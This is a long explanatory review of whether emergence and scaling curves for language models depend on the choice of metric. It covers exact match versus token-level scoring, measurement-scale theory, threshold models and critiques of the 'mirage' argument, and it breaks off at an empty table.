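# Whether scaling and emergence curves in AI evaluations depend on the metric

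## What a capability curve shows and what emergence means

A capability curve is a chart that plots AI models' scores on a test against the models' size, cost or age. Researchers draw these curves to describe past progress and estimate what the next model will be able to do. Most published curves concern large language models, which are programs that learn to predict text and can then answer questions, do arithmetic or write code. On many tests, the scores of these models rise steadily with size. On others, they stay flat across several sizes and then climb steeply. Since 2022, researchers have called an ability emergent when its curve has this second shape. They disagree about whether the shape comes from the models or from the way people score them.

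### Loss and compute

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In pretraining, the first phase of training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text it did not train on. It is the average of −ln p over all the tokens in that text, where p is the probability the model gave to each actual token. A token with p = 0.9 contributes 0.11, one with p = 0.5 contributes 0.69 and one with p = 0.01 contributes 4.6, so a lower loss means better prediction. Pretraining loss is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

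Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimate it at about six operations per parameter per training token. By that rule, the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which took 2.3 × 10²² operations to train, was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Their main finding was that loss falls smoothly with scale. Given enough data, a model with N parameters has a loss of about L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076, where N_c is a constant, so each doubling of N multiplies the loss by 0.95. For compute the exponent is 0.050, so ten times the compute, used optimally, lowers the loss by about 11%.

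Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* that the loss of very large models falls more slowly than the power law predicts. They split the loss into three terms and found, across 32 models, that only one follows a power law, the one that depends on where the correct token ranks among the model's guesses. The law fits this term only slightly better than it fits the whole loss. On Wikipedia text, it accounts for 86% of the variance in the term and 84% of the variance in the loss. Still, splitting the loss this way shows that loss is itself a metric, calculated with a formula that people chose.

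### From one answer to a point on the chart

A benchmark is a fixed set of items, each a single question or task. A trial is one attempt by one model at one item. A metric is the rule for scoring each of the model's answers and averaging the scores into one number.

Suppose a model is asked for the sum 4237 + 5487, an example discussed in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), and it answers 2724 instead of 9724. Three metrics give different results for this same output. Under exact match, which gives 1 if the whole answer is right and 0 otherwise, the answer scores 0. Per-token error, the share of the answer's tokens that are wrong, is one in four if each digit is a token. Absolute error, the size of the mistake, is 7000.

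The next step is to average the scores. If a model gets 30 out of 200 such sums exactly right, its accuracy, the share of trials it answers correctly, is 15%. That accuracy is the height of one point on the chart. The other points show the accuracy of other models, and whoever draws the chart chooses the variable for the horizontal axis.

Accuracy has a chance floor, the score expected from guessing alone. The floor is 25% for a question with four options and practically zero for a four-digit sum. Other metrics have their own floors. The Brier score, for example, is the squared distance between the probabilities a model gives the options and the correct answer, and lower is better. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) notes that a model with no information about the answer, which gives four options equal probability, scores 0.75.

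Each point on a capability curve depends on more than the metric. The blog post *Understanding AI Benchmarks* describes a score as a function of the model, its settings, the scoring and the harness, which is the code that gives the model each test item and collects its answer. A curve isolates the effect of scale only if the settings, scoring and harness stay the same for every model.

### The 2022 definition

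Most academic work uses the definition in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which is that an ability is emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present ...". Wei, Tay and colleagues adapted this from a more general definition, rooted in the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different", that emergence is when quantitative changes in a system produce qualitative changes in its behaviour. They added that, on a chart, the score for an emergent ability stays near random up to some critical scale and then rises well above random.

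Wei and colleagues give the example of an arithmetic test with three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models score close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then improve sharply at 2 × 10²² operations, with a model of 13 billion parameters. In LaMDA, a Google model family, the sharp improvement comes at 10²³ operations, with a model of 68 billion parameters. The threshold therefore differs between model families, and Wei and colleagues say that it is not a fixed property of the ability.

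The one-sentence definition is weaker than the picture that goes with it, because an ability that improved at a constant rate would also be absent in small models and present in large ones once someone chose a threshold for "present". Two of the paper's authors sorted the 210 tasks of one benchmark collection by going through the curves by hand and agreeing on which were emergent. They conceded that "near-random" leaves room for judgement.

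In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, which traced most reported emergence to the choice of metric, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) separated two claims about emergent abilities. One is that they appear sharply, going from absent to present almost at once. The other is that nobody could have predicted them, at least not by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models. Either claim can be true without the other. Water freezes abruptly, for example, but at a predictable temperature. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level of loss. His claim is about predictability, and it could be true even if every score had risen gradually.

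Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell proposed a stricter test in 2025, which Berti and colleagues adopt. It holds that even a steep accuracy curve cannot establish emergence without evidence that the network has reorganised itself internally. By that standard, most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues listed remain untested. The dispute over metrics, however, concerns the 2022 definition and its curves.

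### How BIG-bench measured breakthroughs

Many of those curves come from BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks that 450 researchers compiled, as Nautilus' *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* recounts. On most tasks scores rose smoothly with model size. On some they stayed near zero and then shot up, which the BIG-bench team called breakthrough behaviour. To rank tasks the team gave each one a score for linearity, meaning a smooth response to scale, and another for breakthroughness. Schaeffer and colleagues, who reuse the breakthrough measure under the name emergence score, give it as

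B = s × (max y − min y) / √median((yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁)²)

where the y are the scores of the models in order of size, and s is +1 if the best score belongs to a larger model than the worst score and −1 if it belongs to a smaller one. The measure thus compares the whole range of scores with the typical step from one model to the next. Berti and colleagues work through four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90%. The range is 85, the steps are 5, 10 and 70, the median step is 10, and B is 8.5. An even climb from 5 to 90 over four models would give 3.

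B depends heavily on things other than how steeply scores rise. Scores of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 60% give 600 because the small models hardly differ, which makes the median step tiny. A long run of scores near chance is therefore enough to produce a huge value. The choice of models also matters. If two more models in the first example fell between the last two and scored 45 and 70%, B would drop from 8.5 to 4.25, below the 5 that six evenly rising scores give. The formula uses only the order of model sizes, so a step to a model twice as large counts the same as a step to one forty times as large. B also has no natural cut-off. Berti and colleagues, who report that Schaeffer and colleagues required a score above 100, suggest that 20 might be enough, but their own example of a jump meets neither threshold.

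### Four shapes that people call a jump

A single index cannot distinguish between the different curve shapes called jumps. In the most common one, scores stay near chance and then rise above it. On MMLU, a four-option exam in 57 subjects, the 7-billion-parameter versions of DeepMind's Chinchilla and Gopher score about 25%, which is chance level, while the largest versions, with 70 and 280 billion parameters respectively, score far higher. Wei and colleagues had no models between these sizes, so the chart could show either a sudden leap or a gradual rise over a tenfold or fortyfold increase in size. Models can also improve while their scores stay near chance. On six BIG-bench tasks, Wei and colleagues found that the loss on the correct answers kept improving in small models even though their scores stayed near chance.

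Other claims are only that a curve has become steeper, without a sudden jump in scores. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one capability index, found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

A true discontinuity is a much stronger condition, because the score would have to change by a definite amount however small the increase in scale. No finite set of models can show this, since there is always a gap between neighbouring sizes. The case for a discontinuity therefore has to rest on an argument about what a model of a given size can compute. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) offers such an argument for a retrieval task, where a transformer (the standard design for language models) needs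 a minimum number of layers to solve the task at a given difficulty. Layers come in whole numbers, so scale here increases in steps. But the result does not guarantee that a model with enough layers will learn the task, and a model can also grow wider without adding layers.

The remaining shape, a split between successful and failed runs, appears only when researchers train the same model many times. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on addition problems of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At each model size they used 200 random seeds, the numbers that fix a model's starting parameters and the order of its data. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, depending on whether the model had learned to handle longer sums. As size increases, the most common score jumps at a certain point, while the share of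 successful runs mostly grows gradually, except between two and three layers. Most scaling curves use only one run per size, so improvement on the same task can look sudden or smooth depending on the seed. In a related counting task, Zhao and colleagues were able to pick one seed that gave a sudden curve and another that gave a smooth one.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found a similar split in Pythia, a public family of language models. The study covered ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some runs of the smaller models never learned it, but all ten runs did at both 160 and 410 million parameters. Runs that learned the task did so abruptly and at unpredictable points in training, though earlier on average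 in larger models.

### The horizontal axis

All four shapes also depend on the chart's horizontal axis. Berti and colleagues cite well-known scores for three-digit addition: 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. The slopes between these points are as follows.

| | 6 to 13 billion | 13 to 175 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy | 7 points | 72 points |
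| Gain per added billion parameters | 1.0 points | 0.4 points |
| Gain per doubling of parameters | 6.3 points | 19.2 points |

After 13 billion parameters, the curve gets flatter on a linear axis but three times as steep on a logarithmic one, where each doubling takes up the same width. Nearly all published scaling curves use a logarithmic axis. That is reasonable for quantities that span many orders of magnitude, but it accounts for some of the curves' apparent steepness.

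Changing the measure of scale can change the order of the points. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but took about the same compute to train. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM, a later Google model, beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. A plot against parameters would therefore show the ability in the smaller model but not in the larger ones. Du and colleagues plotted scores against pretraining loss instead. They followed models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters through training and found that scores on MMLU and some other tests stayed near random until the loss fell below a certain level, which was about the same for all three sizes.

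A curve plotted against release date combines the effects of compute, data, better methods and companies' decisions about when to publish. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's chart of loss by date shows little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and then a steep fall. Models improved a great deal in those years, mainly through reasoning and other training after pretraining, which the loss does not measure. A chart of benchmark scores by date would spread that improvement over almost three years, while a chart of the same scores by loss would show a nearly vertical jump, because the two models have almost the same loss.

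Redrawing the chart can undo the choice of axis but not the choice of scoring, which determines what information about each answer is available to plot. The question is therefore whether the chance floor, the change of pace, the discontinuity and the split between runs each come from the model or from the scoring.

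## Which features of a curve survive a change of scale

Replacing every score on a capability curve with its logarithm keeps the scores in the same order but changes the distances between them, so the curve bends differently. Measurement theory, the study of how numbers can represent the properties of things, explains which features of a curve survive every change of scale of this kind and which do not.

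### Ordinal and interval scales

Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, distinguished four types of scale, two of which matter most here. An ordinal scale represents only order. On the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, a higher number means a harder mineral, but the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 8 to 9. Any monotone transformation, meaning one that keeps the numbers in the same order, leaves an ordinal scale as informative as before. An interval scale also represents the size of differences. Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales, and converting one to the other (°F = 1.8 × °C + 32) keeps equal steps equal. An interval scale allows only multiplication by a positive number and addition of a constant.

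The type of scale depends on what people use the numbers to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes counts and probabilities as absolute scales, which allow no change of scale. Accuracy is an absolute scale when it reports the share of items a model got right, but a weaker one when it stands for ability. A more able model should get more items right, but going from 50% to 70% may not take the same increase in ability as going from 70% to 90%. If most of a benchmark's items are of medium difficulty and few are hard, a small increase in ability in the middle of the range will add many points.

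We can use accuracy to rank models by ability, but we need further argument to say how far apart their abilities are. Narens (1981) points out that assuming a particular type of scale means making empirical assumptions about the variable. Anyone who concludes from a steep accuracy curve that ability rose quickly has assumed that accuracy measures ability on an interval scale, where equal differences in accuracy mean equal differences in ability.

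### Interactions that a change of scale can remove

Psychologists faced this problem decades before AI researchers did. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined a memory experiment in which people recall material after 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions. Recall is better in condition 1 at both times, and drops more between the two times in condition 2. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor (time) depends on another (the condition). A researcher would typically conclude that people forget faster in condition 2.

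Loftus then drew four rising curves that could link the quality of the stored information to the probability of recall, and applied each to the same data. With two of them, information also declined faster in condition 2. With another it declined equally fast in both conditions, and with the last it declined faster in condition 1. Under all four curves, memory was better in condition 1 and got worse with time.

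*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives an everyday example. On a 100-kilometre trip, the same 10 km/h increase in speed saves 30 minutes when going from 40 to 50 km/h, but only about 14 minutes when going from 60 to 70 km/h.

An interaction is removable if some monotone transformation can make it vanish. It is non-removable if the lines on the chart cross with at least one of the two factors on the horizontal axis, even if they do not cross with the other factor there. In borderline cases, the lines touch without crossing because one factor has no effect at one level of the other.

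Few psychologists seem to know the distinction between removable and non-removable interactions. Wagenmakers and colleagues showed 100 people, mostly psychology students and faculty, a chart with a removable interaction, and only four identified it as removable. They also examined all 66 significant two-by-two interactions in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging* and classified only four as non-removable, though they had to judge 31 of the 66 by eye because the articles gave too little information.

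### Which model family improved more?

Suppose new releases raise model family A's score on a benchmark from 50% to 70% and family B's from 90% to 97%. Which family improved more depends on the scale.

| Measure of improvement | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy | 20 points | 7 points |
| Gain relative to starting accuracy | 40% | 8% |
| Share of errors eliminated | 40% | 70% |
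| Gain in log-odds | 0.85 | 1.28 |
| Gain in probits | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The log-odds of an accuracy p are ln(p/(1 − p)). Family A's log-odds rise from ln(50/50) = 0 to ln(70/30) = 0.85, and family B's rise from ln(90/10) = 2.20 to ln(97/3) = 3.48. The probit of p is the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies.

On other scales, the two families improve equally. For example, each gains 1.51 on a scale of log-odds plus 3.32 times accuracy, which rises whenever accuracy rises. The difference between the gains is therefore a removable interaction. Testing the models on more items of the same kind would not settle which family improved more, because the answer would still depend on the scale even if all four accuracies were exact.

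The effect sizes support the same conclusion. Family B leads by 33.5 points on average, the new releases add 13.5 points on average, and the interaction is the smallest effect, at 6.5 points. *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) extended Loftus's argument to show that the smallest effect in a two-by-two design is always uninterpretable.

To say which family improved more, we have to assume a scale on which equal steps represent equal improvement. We can say that both families improved, and that B was ahead before and after, without that assumption.

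Matching, which Wagenmakers and colleagues recommend, could give a firmer answer. It means choosing conditions so that the groups start from the same score. Here, a researcher could find an older model in family B that also scored 50% and give both families the same increase in compute. If A then reached 70% and B reached 80%, B would have gained more on every monotone scale. This case would be borderline because it depends on the starting scores being truly equal. If B had instead started at 45% and reached 80%, the lines would cross, and B's gain would include all of A's gain and more.

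### Shapes of whole curves

A change of scale can remove any acceleration from a single rising curve. If the score is y = g(x) and g always increases, relabelling each score y as g⁻¹(y) turns the curve into a straight line. A change of scale can also stop the gap between two curves from widening if both always rise and never meet.

Other features survive any monotone change of scale. If a family's scores rise from 40% to 60% and then fall to 55%, the last score stays below the middle one. A crossing between two curves and the order of the models at each size survive for the same reason. A flat stretch stays flat because equal scores stay equal. A true discontinuity also remains because the scores on either side of it stay apart, although a transformation can change the size of the gap. These features still have to be larger than the sampling error. With 200 items, a fall from 60% to 55% is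 only about one standard error.

Three or more curves can contain further information. The table below is similar to an invented one in Loftus. Its rows can stand for three model families and its columns for three sizes.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family R | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Family Q | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| Family P | 10% | 35% | 55% |

No two of these curves cross, yet no monotone transformation can make all three parallel. If one could, each transformed score would be the sum of a number for the family and a number for the size. Medium R scores higher than large Q (70% against 65%), so R + medium > Q + large. Small Q scores higher than medium P (45% against 35%), so Q + small > P + medium. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling Q and medium gives R + small > P + large. But small R scores 50% and large P scores 55%, which contradicts this. Measurement theorists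 call this test double cancellation. When it fails, the families respond differently to size on any scoring scale.

All of this applies to transforming scores after averaging them. Transforming them before averaging can change which model ranks higher. Suppose three training runs of one model score 10, 50 and 60%, and three runs of another score 38, 40 and 41%. The first model has the higher mean accuracy (40% against 39.7%) but the lower mean log-odds (−0.60 against −0.42). Medians do not have this problem, because the same run is in the middle before and after the transformation.

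Rescoring individual answers can also change which model ranks higher. One model might get 30 of 200 four-digit sums exactly right and every digit wrong in the rest, while a second gets 20 exactly right and one digit wrong in each of the rest. The first model scores higher on exact match, 15% against 10%, but the second has a much lower per-token error, with 22.5% of digits wrong against 85%. A crossing that survives every transformation of exact-match accuracy could therefore disappear when the answers are scored another way.

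### Ceilings and floors

Accuracy cannot go above 100% or below 0%, so scores bunch together near these limits. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) builds this into its model of benchmark scores. It assumes that accuracy rises roughly in line with capability unless a benchmark is too easy or too hard, and uses the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets the steepness and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve. The slope of this curve at a score s is α × s × (1 − s). A small increase in capability thus adds more than eight times as many points at 50% as at 97%.

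Changing to log-odds spreads the bunched scores out again. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which predicts models' missing benchmark scores, includes log-odds and probits among its candidate transformations. Both are infinite at 0% and 100%, so the method first moves those scores slightly inward. How far to move them is a choice. A perfect score has log-odds of 5.3 if it is treated as 99.5%, and 6.9 if it is treated as 99.9%.

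No transformation can recover differences that the scores do not contain. A model with a 0.01% chance of solving each item will score zero on a 200-item test 98% of the time. If its chance rises tenfold, to 0.1%, it will still score zero 82% of the time. Wagenmakers and colleagues warn that tests near chance or near the ceiling have too little statistical power to support a claim that nothing changed. Readers often draw that conclusion from the flat part of an emergence curve.

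The problem is most visible near ceilings and floors, but it also occurs far from them. Gains from 30% to 40% and from 50% to 60% are equal in accuracy, but the first is larger in log-odds (0.44 against 0.41), while the second eliminates a larger share of the errors (20% against 14%).

### The threshold model

A simple model shows how a steady improvement can produce an S-shaped accuracy curve. In *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), each model has a continuous score Z, and a benchmark counts an answer as correct only if Z is above a threshold τ (tau). Accuracy is then

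score = P(Z > τ)

Suppose Z is normally distributed across trials with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean rises by 1 with every tenfold increase in compute. Setting τ = 3 gives the following results.

| Mean of Z | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.1% | 2.3% | 15.9% | 50% | 84.1% | 97.7% | 99.9% |

The steps in Z are equal, but the first adds 2 percentage points of accuracy and the middle two add 34 each. The less Z varies, the steeper the curve. With a standard deviation of 0.25, accuracy goes from 0.003% to 50% to 99.997% as the mean rises from 2 to 3 to 4. With no variation, accuracy jumps from 0 to 100% at the threshold. Exact match over long answers can act as such a threshold, since an answer with one wrong digit scores the same as nonsense.

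Rating scales have several thresholds, one between each pair of neighbouring ratings. Suppose a model's underlying rating is 3.0, and two changes to a prompt each raise it by 0.3. Either change alone gives 3.3, which rounds to 3, but both together give 3.6, which rounds to 4. The changes then seem to work only in combination. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) tested this effect on 150 synthetic datasets based on the answers of three language models. The datasets contained no interactions before rounding. Rounding alone produced interactions large enough that the paper's statistical test should detect them, in one combination of factors for one model and in five to eight for another.

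Averaging over easy and hard items can also hide steady change, as Zhao notes. If accuracy across four models is 80, 70, 60 and 60% on the easy half of the items and 0, 10, 20 and 60% on the hard half, the overall score is 40, 40, 40 and 60%. No transformation of the overall score would show the early progress on hard items, so the two halves need separate scores to reveal it.

The threshold model shows that steady progress could produce an S-shaped curve, but it doesn't establish that the underlying progress is steady. Because P(Z > τ) = P(e^Z > e^τ), e^Z with a threshold of e^τ fits the data exactly as well as Z with a threshold of τ. The same model improves steadily when measured by Z but faster and faster when measured by e^Z. We cannot tell from the accuracy data which of these is the model's real ability, so calling the underlying progress steady also depends on a choice of scale.

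### Grounds for choosing a scale

Crossings and falls in capability curves survive every monotone transformation. Other features of a curve's shape can also be meaningful, because there can be good reasons to prefer one scale to another.

Length has a natural scale because it is additive, so two rods laid end to end are as long as the sum of their lengths. Test scores have no equivalent of joining rods, but Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, describe the Rasch model as a substitute. In this model, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the AI system's ability minus the item's difficulty. When two systems attempt the same item, the difficulty cancels out, so the difference in their log-odds should be the same on every item.

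The claim that two models differ by the same log-odds on every item can be tested. If they solve one item 50% and 73% of the time, they differ by 1.0 in log-odds. On an easier item that the weaker model solves 80% of the time, the stronger model should then succeed about 92% of the time. If such predictions hold across many items, a step in log-odds means the same thing throughout, unlike a step in accuracy. The predictions often fail because some items separate strong from weak models more sharply than others. Followers of Rasch would discard the items that don't fit, while other test theorists would add a parameter for how sharply each item separates models.

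Even a perfect fit would not prove that log-odds are the only proper scale. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) notes that any monotone transformation of the estimated abilities gives an equally valid model, so it remains disputed whether such a scale is truly an interval scale. Wagenmakers and colleagues object similarly to relying on log-odds in psychology, because a simple additive pattern on one scale does not make the patterns on other plausible scales less valid. They suggest checking whether a result holds on several scales. In the example of the two families, B gains more in both log-odds and probits, but A gains more in accuracy.

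Another reason to choose a scale is that it helps with forecasting. Even if nobody knows what a scale measures, it is useful for this if small models' scores lie on a straight line and larger models' scores then fall on the same line. Forecasting scores is harder than getting their order right. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) makes this point about agents, which are models that work through tasks with the help of surrounding software called a scaffold. When the scaffold changes, a ranking carries over as long as the old and new scores rise together closely enough, but predicting the new scores also requires the right slope and intercept. Across eight benchmarks, the relationship was close enough to monotone for rankings to carry over. A scale that is good for forecasting on one benchmark may still be a poor choice for another.

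The practical value of the outcome can also settle which scale to use. Wagenmakers and colleagues accept that it is useful to know that, over a week, older people forget more of what they learned, whatever the scale of the underlying memory process. If a company gives each model family 1,000 independent tasks and every failure costs $100, family A's improvement saves $20,000 and family B's saves $7,000, so accuracy is the right scale and A improved more. If the company cares instead about how long a model can work before someone has to step in, the relevant measure is the average number of tasks per failure. That goes from 2 to 3.3 for A and from 10 to 33 for B, so B improved more.

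## The argument that emergence comes from the metric

Exact match gives no credit for a long answer with one wrong token. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that metrics like this can make steady improvement look like a jump, and that this effect explains most reported emergence. Their paper won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

### From a smooth loss to a jump

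The argument starts from the finding that loss falls smoothly as models grow. For illustration, Schaeffer and colleagues use a power law, in which a model with N parameters has an average loss per token of

loss = (N/c)^α

where c is a positive constant and α a negative one. Any other smooth decline would do.

The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token, so p = e^(−loss). As the loss falls smoothly towards 0, p rises smoothly towards 1.

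Now suppose that an answer is L tokens long and earns credit only if every token is correct. If the model gets each token right with probability p, however it does on the others, then

exact match ≈ p^L = e^(−L × loss)

The expected number of wrong tokens is about L × (1 − p), which changes in proportion to p. Exact match does not.

| Probability of each correct token | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
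|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, 10 tokens | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Exact match, 30 tokens | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Wrong tokens out of 30 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

For a 30-token answer, raising per-token accuracy from 0.80 to 0.90 adds 4 percentage points of exact match, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 70. The number of wrong tokens falls by about three on average each time. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the jump in exact match comes from the metric.

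They add that small test sets and a shortage of large models can make the curve look more abrupt. At a per-token accuracy of p = 0.80, a model gets a 30-token answer right about once in 800 attempts, and so scores zero on a 200-item test 78% of the time. If few large models are tested, the whole rise in accuracy may fall between two neighbouring points on the curve.

On a logarithmic axis of model size, the steepness of the climb depends on α, which sets how fast the loss falls. Longer answers move the whole curve to the right without making it steeper. If loss falls in inverse proportion to size, for example, a model must be three times as large to reach any given score on 30-token answers as on 10-token answers. A chart that covers a limited range of sizes may therefore show only the top of the curve for short answers, but the flat bottom and the climb for long ones.

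This matters for the first premise because the loss on general text falls too slowly to produce the published jumps. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of 0.076, which means that going from 13 to 175 billion parameters lowers the loss by 18%. By the formula, that would raise a score of 8% to only 13%. Over the same increase in size, the well-known scores for three-digit addition rose from 8% to 80%, which requires the loss to fall elevenfold, almost in inverse proportion to size. The earlier rise from 1% to 8%, between 6 and 13 billion parameters, requires a similar rate. A smooth decline in loss can thus account for all three scores, but only if the loss on the answers to these sums falls far faster than the loss Kaplan and colleagues measured on ordinary text.

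### Three tests on the models of 2023

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the argument on GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. They used the four sizes that OpenAI offered to the public in March 2023, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Each prompt gave two worked examples and asked the model to multiply two two-digit numbers or add two four-digit numbers. The team then scored the same outputs by accuracy and by token edit distance, the smallest number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to turn the output into the correct answer.

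Accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped with model size, but token edit distance improved gradually. When the team generated more test items, even the smallest model got more sums exactly right than expected by chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as p^L predicts, while edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length.

The result for small models is the strongest evidence against the 2022 account of emergence, in which scores stay near random up to a critical scale, because the ability was rare in these models rather than absent. The evidence that the curves are smooth is weaker. Berti and colleagues object that the edit-distance curves are irregular, and that the paper reports no error bounds or statistical tests for the match between the formula and the data. They also object to the logarithmic vertical axis on the chart with the larger test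 set, which makes a rise in accuracy from below 10% to nearly 100% look smooth, though it is still a large jump.

The logarithmic axis is reasonable for testing the formula, because the logarithm of p^L is −L × loss. But nobody disputes that accuracy rose steeply, since the formula predicts that. A bigger problem is the 26-fold gap between the models with 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. With only four points and none inside that gap, the data cannot show whether either metric changed steadily or suddenly there.

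The second test used published results from BIG-bench, because outsiders could not query most other model families. Schaeffer and colleagues reasoned that if emergence belonged to particular tasks and models, it should appear under every reasonable metric. At most five of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence by the breakthrough measure. Only four did in a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei, the first author of the 2022 paper, had compiled by hand. More than 92% of the abilities on that list appeared under one of two metrics, exact match or multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise.

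The 92% figure needs to be compared with the share of BIG-bench tasks that use these two metrics. If that share were also 92%, the figure would arise even if the metric had no effect. Comparing different metrics on the same task avoids this problem. For LaMDA, whose outputs were available, the team replaced multiple-choice grade with the Brier score and the jumps disappeared. However, Berti and colleagues point out that this test covered only three tasks, one of which had not looked emergent under the original metric. The direct evidence from BIG-bench therefore comes from two tasks in one model family.

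Schaeffer and colleagues also raise the possibility that some reported jumps are accidents. Roughly 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families make about 88,000 combinations, enough that some curves will be abrupt by chance.

In the third test, the team tried to produce jumps in neural networks that process images, where nobody had reported any. They trained autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it, on a standard set of small photographs. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff rose sharply at a certain network size for some cutoffs. In transformers that classify handwritten characters, accuracy on single images rose gradually. When the team gave credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly, the curve resembled a published emergence curve for MMLU. A third type of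 network, trained to recognise handwritten digits, gave a similar result.

The image experiments show that a metric alone can produce a jump, but they cannot show that the metric produced the jumps in language models. The team also chose the cutoffs to get the effect.

### Some tokens are harder than others

The step from p to p^L has drawn the most technical criticism. Schaeffer and colleagues admit in a footnote that errors are not independent, and in an appendix they call one step an approximation that "would make most mathematicians cry".

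The chance of getting a whole answer right is always the product of the chances of getting each token right given that all the earlier ones were right. It equals p^L if those chances are the same at every position and on every item. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes how, after one error, a model has to continue from a corrupted text. This does not affect exact match, because the answer has already failed, but it can increase the edit distance.

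In arithmetic, some digits of the answer are harder for a model to learn than others. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) reports that a transformer trained to multiply 12-digit numbers got the first and last digits of the product right but often failed on the middle ones, which depend on the most input digits. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) found a milder version of this pattern when a network multiplied a five-digit number by a single digit. The network learned each digit of the answer semi-independently, and learned the first and last digits fastest.

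Suppose a model gets each of the two middle digits of an eight-digit product right 30% of the time and each of the other six right 99% of the time. Its average accuracy per digit is 82%, which gives an estimated exact-match accuracy of 0.82⁸, or 20%, but the actual figure is 8.5% if errors are independent. If accuracy on each middle digit then improves to 95%, exact-match accuracy rises to 85%. Exact match still exaggerates the change, but the model has also made real and rapid progress on the two middle digits. Average accuracy per digit rises only from 82% to 98%.

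Differences between items have the opposite effect. A model that gets every digit right in 30 of 200 four-digit sums and every digit wrong in the rest has a per-digit accuracy of 15%. The formula predicts an exact-match rate of 0.05%, but the actual rate is 15%.

A change in exact match can also be too large to come from small gains per token. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained small transformers to multiply four-digit numbers and found that putting a space between digits raised exact match from 1% to 89%. If all eight digits of the product were equally hard and errors were independent, accuracy per digit would have had to rise from 56% to 98.5%.

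In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested the formula on the newer models Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using about 200,000 prompts for eight tasks, such as adding numbers and reversing lists. A constant, independent error rate per token did not fit the results well. They propose instead that small errors in the attention mechanism, which determines how much each earlier token influences the next, add up over the task, and that the model produces a wrong token once the total error crosses a threshold.

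Their formula has two parameters: r, the noise per token, and q, which is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. When q = 2, it reduces to

exact match = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

where c is the length of the task. The two formulas give quite different predictions for a model that scores 90% at length 10.

| Length of task | 5 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
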